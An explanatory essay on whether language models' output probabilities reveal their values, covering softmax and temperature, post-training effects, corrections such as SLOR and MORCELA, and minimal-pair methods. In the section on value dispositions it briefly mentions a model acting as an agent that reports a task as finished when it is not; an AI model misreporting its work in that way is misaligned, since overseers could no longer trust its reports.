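# When output likelihoods reveal a language model's values and when they mislead

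## Background: likelihoods, values, competence and performance

A large language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every unit of text that could come next. Chat assistants run on such models. Because people ask these assistants for advice and give them tasks, researchers want to know what the models value, if anything, such as whether they favour honesty over kindness or one political programme over another. The program contains no readable list of values, so researchers infer them from measurements, most of which are probabilities or depend on probabilities.

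A language model may assign a sentence high probability because it favours the view expressed, or because the sentence is short, uses common words and appears often in print. The probability is therefore only indirect evidence of the model's values. Linguists faced the same problem when they asked whether a sentence's probability indicates how grammatical it is, and some of their solutions may also apply to values.

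### How a model produces text

Models read and write *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. A typical vocabulary holds tens of thousands of them. At each step the network computes one raw score per token, the *logit*, which can be any number, positive or negative. The *softmax* function then turns logits into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides the result by the sum over the whole vocabulary:

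pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose the text so far is "Honesty is", and pretend that the vocabulary has only three tokens.

| Next token | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability | At temperature 0.5 | At temperature 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| important | 3 | 20.09 | 0.705 | 0.879 | 0.547 |
| rare | 2 | 7.39 | 0.259 | 0.119 | 0.331 |
| overrated | 0 | 1.00 | 0.035 | 0.002 | 0.122 |

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits (Aboulalaâ, 2026, *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*). Here the difference of 3 between "important" and "overrated" gives odds of e³, or about 20 to 1.

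The software writes by drawing one token at random according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and running the network again. Aboulalaâ compares the draw to throwing a dart at a line divided into pieces, one for each token, with lengths equal to the tokens' probabilities. The piece for "important" is the longest, but the dart lands on a different piece about three times in ten.

*Temperature* is a setting that adjusts token probabilities before the model samples a token. The software divides every logit by the temperature T and then applies the softmax. This changes the odds between tokens but not their ranking. In the example, "important" beats "overrated" by 20 to 1 at temperature 1, by about 400 to 1 at 0.5 and by 4.5 to 1 at 2. So if a researcher samples many answers and counts them, the counts depend on the temperature.

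Researchers can avoid this by reading the probabilities directly, where the provider allows it. *Certain but not Probable?* (Toney-Wails and Wails, 2025) used two commercial interfaces, from OpenAI and DeepSeek, that returned only the 20 most probable tokens at each step. Other providers return no probabilities, so researchers have to sample outputs and count them. According to Aboulalaâ, users also can no longer change the default sampling settings of several leading models, so researchers can't always choose the temperature.

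The probability of a longer text, its *string probability*, follows from the chain rule. Multiply the probability of each token given everything before it:

P(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Suppose the model gives a full stop a probability of 0.4 after "Honesty is important". The continuation "important." then has probability 0.705 × 0.4, or 0.28. If the three further tokens in "important to me." have probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, that continuation has probability 0.007. This is forty times smaller, though nobody would read the longer version as forty times less committed to honesty. Each extra token multiplies the total by at most 1, so length alone tends to lower a string's probability. Linguists can correct for length and word frequency with the syntactic log-odds ratio (SLOR).

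### Base models and post-trained models

What a language model's probabilities can reveal depends on what developers trained it on, and they train it in stages. In pretraining, the first stage, they adjust the network's parameters until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. This produces a *base model*, which the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes as generally not yet suited to practical use. Developers then train the model on example instructions and responses, and after that on judgments of which responses are better. The result is a *post-trained model*, which behaves as an assistant.

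The probability a base model assigns to a passage estimates how often it occurs among passages of the same length. High probability therefore means "typical, not correct", as Aboulalaâ puts it. The training text includes the work of preachers, satirists and novelists writing dialogue for villains, and the base model has to predict all of it. What people write is also not a representative sample of what they think. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) cites the finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow. Moral views that everyone shares could be underrepresented in the same way, since few people will write down that one should not push strangers down the stairs.

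Post-training changes the target. The example responses form a selected set, helpful ones only, so their distribution already differs from that of ordinary text. In the reward stage, developers typically fit a second network to human judgments of responses, and this reward model gives each response a score. They then train the language model towards high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Aboulalaâ gives the ideal solution:

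new probability of a response ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The constant β sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose response A was half as likely as response B before this stage but earns a reward higher by 1. With β at 0.5, A ends up 3.7 times as likely as B. With β at 0.1, it ends up about 11,000 times as likely. The graders' preference is the same in both cases and only β differs, but anyone who used the final odds to measure the strength of a preference would describe two very different models.

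The formula also suggests a remedy, which is to measure how the log-odds change from the earlier model to the later one. At the ideal solution, this change equals the difference in reward divided by β. Real training only approximates that solution, though, and the reward reflects what the reward model scored highly, which may or may not have become a lasting tendency of the language model.

Wagner and Abend use a biased coin to separate three easily confused quantities. Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time. A model that completes text should output "heads" as often as writers do in such passages, whatever the coin's bias. If the task is to predict the toss, the best policy is to answer "heads" with probability 1. A model asked for the chance of heads should answer "60%". In their view, post-training pushes models towards prediction, so a token probability near 1 is to be expected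 and is little evidence of the coin's bias.

Measured probabilities fit this account. Toney-Wails and Wails had GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat flip a coin, roll a die and make eight other random choices, five times per wording. Both models answered "heads" on every flip and 4 on every roll. Even when the prompt specified a fair coin, the average probability of "heads" was 0.999 for GPT-4.1 and 0.998 for DeepSeek-Chat. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that this collapse onto one output persists when the temperature changes, although the same models can accurately describe the right distribution when asked. Its comparison with base models suggests that post-training makes the problem worse.

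Researchers disagree about whether this mismatch is a defect. Toney-Wails and Wails treat it as a reason for distrust in tasks that involve chance, while Wagner and Abend hold that expecting a match at all is a category error. Both readings have much the same implication for the study of values. GPT-4.1 can give heads a probability of 0.999 in a coin flip, and nobody takes this to mean that it strongly prefers heads. A probability of 0.999 on "honesty" in a choice between honesty and loyalty need not mean a strong preference either. It could come from a slight preference that training has amplified.

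### What would count as having a value

A *value disposition* is a tendency to favour some outcomes or actions over others across different wordings and situations. The definition does not require feelings or consciousness.

A disposition to favour honesty over politeness should be stable across wordings. If the model picks the honest reply when asked "Should you tell her?" and the polite one when asked "Would it be right to tell her?", the wording is determining its choice. The disposition should also be general, appearing in a letter of reference as well as in a quiz about white lies. Finally, it should influence action. A model that endorses honesty in a questionnaire but, working as an agent, reports a task as finished when it is not has at best a disposition to talk about honesty. Van Duijn and colleagues describe cases in which models' statements do not match their conduct as agents.

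All three are matters of degree, and no agreed threshold exists. Existing measurements suggest that the requirement of generality is hard to meet. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) compares the values inferred from a model's short and long answers and finds only a weak correlation. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) varies the context in which a model is deployed. In a study of 15 countries and six traits, changing the context significantly shifted how models ranked the countries. Context affected measured preferences and values far more than paraphrase, option order or temperature did. Across 50 outcomes from different domains, the overall ranking stayed mostly stable, but rankings within the more subjective categories shifted. So did the exchange rates, meaning how much of one outcome the model would trade for another.

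These results have at least two explanations. The models may have no general dispositions of the kind the researchers were looking for, or they may have some that are hard to detect from a short answer or in an unusual context. Unstable measurements therefore leave open the question of whether models have value dispositions at all.

### Competence and performance

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished *competence*, "the speaker-hearer's knowledge of his language", from *performance*, "the actual use of language in concrete situations". Ordinary speech is full of false starts and changes of plan. What people say depends on their knowledge of the language, but also on memory limits, distraction and slips. Chomsky thought the linguist's job was to work out, from this messy record, the system of rules that the speaker has mastered.

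Competence and performance can diverge in both directions. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) give the example of a student who knows the material but panics and fails the test, and another who knows nothing but cheats and passes. A test result therefore doesn't prove that an ability is present or missing. Millière and Rathkopf complain that research on language models usually considers only the possibility of success without competence.

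Millière and Rathkopf define performance and competence without using the word "knowledge", which may assume too much about a machine. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Anything else that affects the result is an auxiliary factor. In one of their examples, a researcher can test a model's grammar by asking it whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" is the better sentence, or by comparing the probabilities it gives to the two strings. Comparing probabilities often yields better results, because answering the question also requires the ability to judge sentences explicitly, which is a different skill from tracking grammar. A base model may also fail the question because it does not reply in the required format.

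Chomsky also warned that human speakers' reports about their own competence may be wrong, though they can still be useful evidence. The same warning applies to a questionnaire that asks a model what it values. It is less clear whether the whole distinction between competence and performance applies to values, because a test of values, unlike a grammar test, may not have right answers.

### From a probability to a value

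Inferring a language model's values from its output likelihoods would require a *linking function*, a rule that turns a measured quantity into an estimate of the property of interest. There may be no such function for likelihoods and values. In a mercury thermometer, the linking function is a rule about how mercury expands, which converts the height of the column into a temperature. The rule works because people know what else could move the column and can keep it from doing so.

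*What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) explains that a sentence's probability depends on both how likely its message is and whether it expresses that message grammatically. An ungrammatical sentence can therefore be more probable than a grammatical one. GPT-2, an early language model, gives a lower probability to the correct "The moons emerge" than to the incorrect "The moon emerge", because people mostly write about one moon and the rarity of the plural message outweighs the grammatical error. The paper also works out the conditions under which comparing sentences' probabilities can still reveal the effect of grammar.

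Inferring values from likelihoods also requires a linking function, and this one is harder to specify. The toy model discussed earlier gave "Honesty is important" 20 times the likelihood of "Honesty is overrated". Some of that ratio may come from "important" being the more common word and the phrase being a cliché, and in a post-trained model the reward stage may have widened a small difference. A crude linking function ignores these factors and treats the whole ratio as a sign of strong attachment to honesty. A usable one would have to state how much of the ratio each factor explains and how much reflects a value, and the part attributed to a value should help predict what the model does elsewhere.

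Researchers have tried to read values from five quantities. Three are probabilities, while the fitted utility and the refusal rate summarise choices and replies.

- Sentence likelihood is the probability that a model gives to a whole statement, such as "Lying is wrong".
- Answer likelihood is the probability of each complete answer to a moral or political question, given the question.
- Option-label probability is the probability of "A", "B" or another label as the first token of the reply to a multiple-choice question.
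- A fitted utility is a number for each outcome, which researchers choose so that the numbers reproduce, as nearly as possible, the model's choices between many pairs of outcomes.
- The refusal rate is the share of requests in a set that a model declines.

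## Correcting sentence probability for length and word frequency

Two statements of the same view can have very different probabilities. "Lying is wrong" is shorter than "It is wrong to tell untruths" and uses more common words, so a model will almost certainly give it a higher probability. Linguists developed formulas that correct for both effects so they could predict how natural a sentence sounds to people.

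### How length and rare words lower a probability

The formulas use the logarithm of the string probability, which turns the product of token probabilities into a sum. With natural logarithms, a token with probability 0.5 contributes −0.7 and a token with probability 0.001 contributes −6.9. Every added token lowers the total, and the least probable tokens lower it most.

A sentence's length and the rarity of its words have little to do with whether it is good English. *Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability* (Lau, Clark and Lappin, 2016) points out that joining two acceptable sentences with "and" often produces another acceptable sentence, though its probability may be little more than the product of their probabilities. The paper also compares "I saw a cat" with "I saw a yak". People find these about equally acceptable, but the second is much less probable because "yak" is a much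 rarer word.

Setting a low probability threshold for acceptable sentences doesn't help. The probabilities of all possible sentences must add up to 1, so at most a million sentences can have a probability of one in a million or more, but the number of acceptable English sentences is unlimited. One sentence in the study, about people going hunting, occurs only once in a collection of almost 5 million sentences, yet people rated its naturalness 3.69 out of 4 on average.

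Lau and colleagues measured acceptability, meaning how natural a sentence sounds to speakers. To get sentences of varying quality, they used Google Translate to translate 600 English sentences of 8 to 25 words into Norwegian, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, and then back into English. Online workers then rated 2,500 sentences drawn from the originals and the translations. Sentence length correlated only weakly with the average rating, at between −0.09 and −0.13 depending on the rating scale. The ratings were also reliable, since averages from a two-point scale, a four-point scale and a slider correlated with one another at 0.92 or more.

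These figures cover only short and moderately long sentences. According to the same paper, word frequency has some effect on acceptability, so a correction should remove only the part of the frequency effect that doesn't appear in people's judgments.

### The syntactic log-odds ratio

The corrections combine three numbers:

- *p* is the sentence's log probability according to the model.
- *u* is its unigram log probability, the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' overall frequencies. It is the log probability the sentence would have if someone drew each token at random, ignoring context.
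- *ℓ* is the sentence's length in tokens (Lau and colleagues counted words).

Lau and colleagues trained several kinds of language model on about 100 million words each and compared the models' scores with people's ratings. A recurrent neural network, an older design than current models use, did best on the translated sentences. The table gives its results for 2,500 sentences based on English Wikipedia.

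| Score | Formula | Correlation with human ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log probability | p | 0.44 |
| Mean log probability | p/ℓ | 0.46 |
| Log probability minus frequency | p − u | 0.33 |
| Log probability divided by frequency | −p/u | 0.55 |
| SLOR | (p − u)/ℓ | 0.57 |

For comparison, one person's ratings correlated with the average of everyone else's at 0.74 to 0.78, depending on the method of calculation. Subtracting frequency without dividing by length made the predictions worse than no correction. This is probably because most tokens are more likely in context than out of it, so each of them adds to p − u and long sentences score higher just for being long.

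The syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR, removes both effects:

SLOR = (p − u)/ℓ

Pauls and Klein (2012), in *Large-Scale Syntactic Language Modeling with Treelets*, had introduced the formula for a different task, telling real English sentences from automatically generated bad ones. They wanted to avoid penalising sentences for using rare words. They called the formula a crude way of "subtracting out" the contribution of meaning, and they noticed that some of that contribution remained, so an ungrammatical sentence could get a good score if it made sense.

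SLOR was the most consistent whole-sentence formula across test sets in English, German, Spanish and Russian. Scores based on only the least probable words in a sentence often did slightly better, reaching a correlation of 0.62 with human ratings on the Wikipedia sentences. SLOR did worse than raw log probability on one test set, 133 short sentences from a syntax textbook. There, the Wikipedia-trained recurrent network's SLOR correlated with ratings at 0.25, compared with 0.35 for its raw log probability. The correction therefore helped with some kinds of sentence and hurt with others, even when human ratings were available as a target.

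Hu and colleagues give SLOR a useful interpretation. Write both p and u as sums over tokens, and the formula becomes

SLOR = (1/ℓ) Σₙ [log P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁) − log P(wₙ)]

The expression in brackets is the *pointwise mutual information* between a token and the text before it. It measures how much more probable the token is in this context than in general. Suppose "policy" makes up one word in 10,000 of ordinary text but has a probability of 0.5 after "Honesty is the best". The context makes it 5,000 times as probable, so its pointwise mutual information is log 5,000, or about 8.5. SLOR is the average of these values over the sentence.

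SLOR corrects for how common a sentence's words are but not for how common the sentence itself is, so it does a poor job of filtering out clichés. It gives high scores to sentences whose words predict one another, and the words of a stock phrase do this extremely well. "Honesty is the best policy" may therefore score far above a fresh statement of the same opinion simply because it is familiar.

The size of a single score is also hard to interpret. *Meaning Beyond Truth Conditions* (2025) describes SLOR as the additional probability a model assigns to a sentence compared with the same words in no particular order, and notes that no standard exists for reading its absolute values. Researchers can only compare scores. Take two invented sentences, the second slightly longer and with rarer words:

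| | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log probability, p | −30 | −42 |
| Unigram log probability, u | −54 | −73.5 |
| Length, ℓ | 6 | 7 |
| Mean log probability, p/ℓ | −5 | −6 |
| SLOR, (p − u)/ℓ | 4 | 4.5 |

Sentence 1 is e¹², or about 160,000, times as probable as sentence 2, and it still has the higher log probability after dividing by length. But sentence 2 has rarer words, with an average unigram log probability of −10.5 against −9 for sentence 1. Context made the average token about 90 times as probable in sentence 2 and about 55 times as probable in sentence 1, so SLOR ranks sentence 2 higher.

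### How much to correct

SLOR subtracts the whole of u for every model. Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2024), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, doubted that one correction could suit them all. Their alternative, MORCELA (Magnitude-Optimized Regression for Controlling Effects on Linguistic Acceptability), has two adjustable numbers:

MORCELA = (p − βu + γ)/ℓ

The first, β, sets how much of the word-frequency term to subtract. The second, γ, is a fixed amount added before dividing by length, so it raises the scores of short sentences more. A γ of 6 adds 1 to the score of a six-token sentence but only 0.5 to that of a twelve-token sentence. Setting β to 1 and γ to 0 gives SLOR, and setting both to 0 gives the mean log probability.

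In the invented example, suppose β is 0.5 and γ is 0. Sentence 1 now scores (−30 + 27)/6 = −0.5 and sentence 2 scores (−42 + 36.75)/7 = −0.75, so sentence 1 is ahead again. If γ stays at 0, sentence 2 scores higher once β exceeds two thirds, even though the sentences and the model's probabilities are the same.

Tjuatja and colleagues let human ratings choose the two numbers. For each model they fitted a linear regression:

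rating ≈ a(p/ℓ) + b(u/ℓ) + c(1/ℓ) + d

They then set β = −b/a and γ = c/a. If word frequency does little to predict the ratings once the regression accounts for the model's probabilities, b is close to zero and so is β.

The ratings came from an earlier study in which native speakers in the United States judged example sentences from a linguistics journal on a scale from 1 to 7. Tjuatja and colleagues used 1,450 of these sentences, all from pairs of one acceptable and one unacceptable sentence with equally plausible meanings. They tested two families of base models, Pythia (up to 12 billion parameters) and OPT (up to 30 billion), and checked each formula on sentences they hadn't used to fit it. To find a realistic ceiling, they randomly split each sentence's raters into two groups, whose ratings correlated at 0.860.

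MORCELA predicted the ratings better than SLOR for every model. The largest gains in correlation were 0.17 over SLOR and 0.33 over raw log probability, both for Pythia models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters. A gain of 0.17 closed 46% of the gap between SLOR and the human ceiling. This is a large improvement from adding two parameters to SLOR, but more than half of the gap remains.

The fitted values show that SLOR overcorrects. Every β was below 1, so subtracting all of u removes too much. Dividing by length alone scores long sentences too high, since every γ was above 0. Most of the improvement came from γ. Fitting β alone helped little or not at all, but once γ was fitted, also fitting β was worth the added complexity for all but one model.

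Larger models needed less correction for frequency, apparently because they predict rare words better. The name of a chemical compound is rare in English but common in an article about that compound. A model that makes good use of context gives the name a high probability there, so the name's rarity hardly lowers p. SLOR still corrects for the full rarity, which makes the sentence's score too high. Tjuatja and colleagues checked this explanation on about 100 million tokens of text. The Pythia models whose predictions depended least on a token's overall frequency generally had the lowest β and agreed best with human ratings.

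Some models may need no correction for word frequency. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) reviews later work with BERT and XLNet, two early models that use the transformer design, as current systems do. The best formula for them corrected only for length, dividing the log probability by ((5 + ℓ)/6)^0.8. Its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.70 to 0.74, and it would rank sentence 1 higher in the invented example. So the right correction depends on the model. Tjuatja and colleagues, who tested only English sentences, warn that their fitted numbers may also change with larger and more varied data.

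### Where the word frequencies come from

After choosing β, a researcher still has to calculate u. Researchers commonly count words in a convenient collection of text, whose word frequencies may differ from those the model learned. In *Revisiting the Estimation of Unigram Surprisal in Computational Psycholinguistics*, Hopton, Re and colleagues (2026) argue that the two probabilities being compared should come from the same model. They estimate a word's frequency by having the model generate many texts and calculating how often the word occurs in them.

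Their example compares "salt" and "coriander" as endings for "The soup was seasoned with". With frequencies from a standard word list, the pointwise mutual information is nearly equal, at 11.66 for "salt" and 11.52 for "coriander". With frequencies from the model itself, the values are 16.67 and 22.94, which puts "coriander" far ahead. The model's probability for each word in the sentence is the same in both calculations, so the whole difference comes from the baseline word frequencies.

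Researchers seldom take word frequencies from the model's own training data. *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference* (2025) uses SLOR as a control variable in a study of human ratings. It takes sentence probabilities from GPT-2 and OPT but word frequencies from Wikipedia, because the models' training data are not public. Tjuatja and colleagues came closer for the OPT family by estimating frequencies from 100,000 texts that its 30-billion-parameter model had generated.

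Choosing a word-frequency baseline is harder for post-trained models. Hopton and colleagues note that instruction training moves a model's probabilities away from the frequencies of ordinary text. A word list drawn from books and websites therefore reflects a different kind of writing from the model's. The researcher could use the assistant's own output instead, but its word frequencies will depend on the requests people make.

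### Testing SLOR on changing judgments

A good linking function should track changes in the property it measures as well as differences between sentences. Lu, Merchan and colleagues (2024) tested whether SLOR does this, using GPT-2 Small, in *Can Syntactic Log-Odds Ratio Predict Acceptability and Satiation?* They first confirmed that SLOR predicts acceptability across a wide range of sentence types, though it explained only 30% of the variation in ratings. Hu and colleagues likewise found that SLOR does poorly at separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences that aren't matched.

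Lu and colleagues then turned to *satiation*, the tendency of odd sentences to sound better after a person has read many like them. They used three types of question that most English speakers find unnatural:

- Complex-noun-phrase questions, such as "Who does the king believe the claim that the prince envied?"
- "Whether" questions, such as "What does the tourist wonder whether the lion attacked?"
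- Subject questions, such as "What does the janitor think a bottle of can remove the stain?"

In earlier experiments, people's ratings of all three question types rose with exposure, but more slowly for complex-noun-phrase questions. To imitate exposure, Lu and colleagues trained a separate copy of GPT-2 on each type, using 15 questions of that type and 30 other sentences. SLOR rose to almost three times its earlier value for all three types. But unlike people's ratings, it rose about as much for complex-noun-phrase questions as for "whether" questions, and more than for subject questions.

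Repetition was one possible explanation, since the complex-noun-phrase questions had all contained "believe the claim that". When Lu and colleagues varied the wording and reran the experiment, SLOR only about doubled this time, which confirms that repetition had inflated the first result, but the order of the three types stayed the same.

A final experiment tested whether exposure to one type of question carries over to another. People who have read many "whether" questions become more tolerant of subject questions too, more so than people who have read ordinary yes-or-no questions. In GPT-2, however, training on yes-or-no questions raised the SLOR of subject questions slightly more than training on "whether" questions did.

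The formula may not be the cause of these mismatches. Further training may poorly imitate what happens when a person reads 15 strange sentences, and GPT-2 Small may respond to different features of a sentence than the ones people notice. The study covers only one small model, but it shows that a score can predict ratings reasonably well in general and still misidentify which changes are largest. This matters for values because researchers often train a model further and then measure whether its values have changed.

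SLOR also does less well when people judge a statement's content. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) examines generics, which are general statements about a kind, such as "Birds lay eggs", that people accept or reject as claims about the world. In six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, SLOR correlated with people's acceptance at 0.29 to 0.43. When asked directly, the models gave answers that correlated with it at 0.51 to 0.84. Statements of value are similar, because what matters is whether someone accepts the claim.

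Even for ordinary acceptability, asking a model to rate sentences can predict human judgments better than using its probabilities. Lappin reports an experiment by Jang and colleagues in which several recent models' prompted ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.84 to 0.89, while length-corrected probabilities correlated at 0.72 to 0.79. LLaVA-1.5 was an exception. Its probabilities did well, but its prompted ratings correlated at only 0.39, apparently because its developers had not trained it to follow prompts.

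### The missing criterion for values

Tjuatja and colleagues could choose β and γ to match people's ratings. Suppose that sentence 1 in the invented example recommends keeping promises and sentence 2 recommends breaking them when they become inconvenient. With γ at 0, the model appears to favour keeping promises if β is below two thirds and breaking them if β is above two thirds. Researchers could use human ratings to choose β if they were asking which sentence is better English, but they have no agreed equivalent for studying a model's values.

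*Assert, don't describe* (2026) measures how further training changes models' responses to questions about animal welfare by comparing the mean log probabilities of a favourable and an unfavourable answer. Taking the mean adjusts for a difference in length of about 1.26 tokens between the answers, but using it without further correction amounts to choosing 0 for both β and γ in MORCELA. That choice may be harmless if the two answers use equally common words, but if they don't, word frequency can dominate the result. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) found that words such as "The" and "A" were near the top of many lists of a model's most probable answers, and that subtracting one list from another brought out more meaningful words.

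Word frequency is also less clearly a nuisance when measuring values. Using "cat" instead of "yak" doesn't make a sentence more grammatical, so a correction can safely remove the difference in their frequencies. But suppose post-training has led an assistant to bring up honesty in all sorts of conversations. If the researcher follows Hopton and colleagues and takes word frequencies from the assistant's own output, "honesty" becomes a common word and SLOR subtracts its high frequency, which could remove evidence of a value. Taking the frequencies from the base model would preserve that evidence, but also every verbal habit that post-training has instilled, such as opening replies with "Certainly".

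The most obvious target for fitting a correction is people's moral judgments. A researcher could choose β and γ so that the scores match how strongly people endorse each statement. Fitting to human judgments makes sense for acceptability, because the aim there is to predict those judgments. For values, it would assume much of what the researcher wants to find out. The fitting would favour whichever correction made the model look most like the people who supplied the ratings, and could hide real differences between the model and those people.

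Using paraphrases would avoid that assumption. Researchers could write each view in several ways, varying sentence length and word frequency, and choose β and γ so that all versions of a view score about the same. This would be a good test of whether the correction removes the effects of wording, but it can't be the only one, since a formula that gave every sentence the same score would also pass. Passing the test also wouldn't show that a remaining difference between two views reflects a value, because one view may simply be more common in print.

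Researchers could also create models whose values they know, for example by training copies of one model to favour honesty to different degrees, and look for the β and γ that rank the copies correctly. They would need separate evidence that the training produced a general disposition and not just a habit of repeating certain phrases, the problem Lu and colleagues met with "believe the claim that". The fitted β and γ might not carry over to other models, given how much β varied within the Pythia family.

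The closest counterpart to human ratings is probably the model's own behaviour, since a value disposition should influence what a model does. Researchers could fit β and γ to its choices in one set of tasks and check whether the corrected scores predict its choices in others. The tasks would have to vary enough in wording and setting that the choices don't depend on the phrasing of a few prompts. Otherwise the correction would be fitted to the effects of phrasing it is supposed to remove.

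## What controlled pairs show that single probabilities cannot

Formulas such as SLOR adjust a sentence's score after the model produces it, but researchers can also choose sentences that need little adjustment. A *minimal pair* is two texts that differ only in the feature under test, such as "The key is here" and "The key are here". Length and word choice are almost the same in both, so their effects largely cancel when a researcher subtracts one log probability from the other, and the remaining difference should reflect the grammar. Linguists tested language models this way for years with only brief, informal justification. Hu and colleagues gave a formal justification that also shows when the method fails.

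### How a pair isolates grammar

Hu and colleagues begin with how sentences come about. A writer has a message in mind and puts it into words, either grammatically or with an error. The probability of a string *s* adds up all the ways this process could have produced it:

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

Here *m* is a message, *g* records whether the writer followed the rules of grammar, and the sum runs over every message and both values of *g*. To keep the mathematics simple, messages are defined so narrowly that each has exactly one grammatical wording.

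Errors are rare, so nearly all of a grammatical sentence's probability comes from writers who meant what it says. An ungrammatical sentence gets most of its probability from writers who made one slip while expressing a similar message. Let ε be the chance of an error and K the number of different errors a writer could make. Then, approximately:

log P(grammatical sentence) ≈ log P(m)

log P(ungrammatical sentence) ≈ log P(m) + log(ε/K)

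If both sentences express the same message, log P(m) cancels in the subtraction and only the penalty for the error remains.

These formulas explain how "The moon emerge" can be more probable than the correct "The moons emerge", as it was in GPT-2. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 in 1,000 sentences is meant to say that the moon emerges, 1 in a million is meant to say that several moons emerge, and any particular slip has a 1 in 500 chance.

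| Sentence | Most likely message | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The moon emerges | one moon | 1 in 1,000 |
| The moon emerge | one moon, with an error | 1 in 500,000 |
| The moons emerge | several moons | 1 in 1,000,000 |

"The moon emerge" is 500 times less probable than "The moon emerges", which has the same message, but twice as probable as "The moons emerge". It differs from each by one letter, and Hu and colleagues count both comparisons among the seven minimal pairs in their example. However, they define a minimal pair as one where the ungrammatical sentence is probably a botched version of the grammatical one's message, and "The moon emerge" is more likely to be a botched "The moon emerges" than a botched "The moons emerge". So a one-letter difference in wording doesn't guarantee that the message is the same.

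### Three predictions

Hu and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. They used GPT-2 and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 for English, and smaller models from the same two families for Chinese.

The first prediction is that the log probabilities of the two sentences in a minimal pair rise and fall together, because both depend on the same message. This correlation should weaken as the sentences differ more in meaning. The researchers measured that difference with a separate model that represents each sentence as a point in space, with similar meanings close together. Both parts of the prediction largely held in both languages.

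The second prediction is that the difference in log probability within a pair tracks the difference in how acceptable people find the two sentences. A plausible message raises both people's ratings and the model's probabilities, but this effect also cancels within a pair. The English pairs came from articles in a linguistics journal and the Chinese ones from a syntax textbook. Some pairs joined unrelated sentences, such as one about apples falling onto a lower deck and "The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence", so the researchers dropped the quarter of pairs whose wording differed most.

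The predicted correlation appeared in both languages. In English, it also weakened as the paired sentences diverged in meaning, but this trend was not clear in Chinese. Hu and colleagues suggest several possible reasons: the English pairs covered a wider range of distances in meaning, Chinese speakers' ratings may reflect somewhat different factors, and the model used to embed the Chinese sentences may have been worse. The Chinese set was also small, with 213 pairs before filtering against 1,883 in English, so a weak trend would have been hard to detect.

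The third prediction is that probability may separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when they are not compared in pairs. The researchers pooled the English sentences and calculated the *area under the curve*, which is the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. A value of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. None of the five formulas they tried, including SLOR and the mean log probability, gave a value above 0.75. Within minimal pairs, the same models scored the grammatical sentence higher about 80% of the time.

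These two figures measure the same kind of success, but one comes from matched sentences and the other from random ones. In a random comparison the message terms don't cancel, so with the invented numbers above, a grammatical sentence is less probable than an ungrammatical one whenever its message is more than 500 times rarer. For example, "Cordelia went to the store herself" may well be less probable than "He went to the store herself", since few people write about anyone called Cordelia.

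### The demand for a threshold

The linguist Evelina Leivada and two co-authors had already objected to minimal pairs in 2024. As Hu and colleagues report it, the argument is that people can tell a sentence is ungrammatical without seeing a correct version next to it. If a model's probabilities reflected a real grasp of grammar, some threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. On this view, a model that needs a comparison differs from people in an important way.

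Hu and colleagues reply that their framework predicts the missing threshold. A model that has mastered the grammar will still give a low probability to a correct sentence with an unusual message, because it is trained to predict text. They add that a fair test has to suit whatever is being tested.

In a new experiment, the critics (Leivada, Montero and colleagues, 2025, *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*) took 50 ordinary sentences and changed the ending of each in four ways. In "John was craving a glass of cold water", they replaced "cold water" with "cold beer", "water cold" (ungrammatical), "cold tears" (odd) or "cold laptops" (nonsensical). If low probability were a mark of bad grammar, the ungrammatical endings should have been the least probable type. But the nonsensical endings were less probable than the ungrammatical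 ones in all eight models. The odd endings were also less probable than the ungrammatical ones in one model, and did not differ significantly from them in the other seven.

Leivada and colleagues compare using minimal pairs to diagnosing post-traumatic stress disorder with a questionnaire about life satisfaction. If you know that exactly one of two people has the disorder, the less satisfied person is a good guess. But the questionnaire can't diagnose someone you know nothing else about, because people can be unhappy for many reasons.

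This experiment's results fit the equation above, since replacing water with laptops produces a message that hardly anybody expresses. The two sides mostly disagree about what a successful comparison proves. A minimal pair can show that a model is sensitive to a grammatical difference the researcher introduced, but it can't identify the cause of a low probability when several things have changed. This limitation is much more serious for values than for grammar.

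A threshold for grammar may still exist inside the model. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on *hidden states*, the lists of numbers that a network computes on the way to its output. The training examples were ordinary sentences and copies with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. The classifier was better than string probability at separating unpaired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, but worse at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones.

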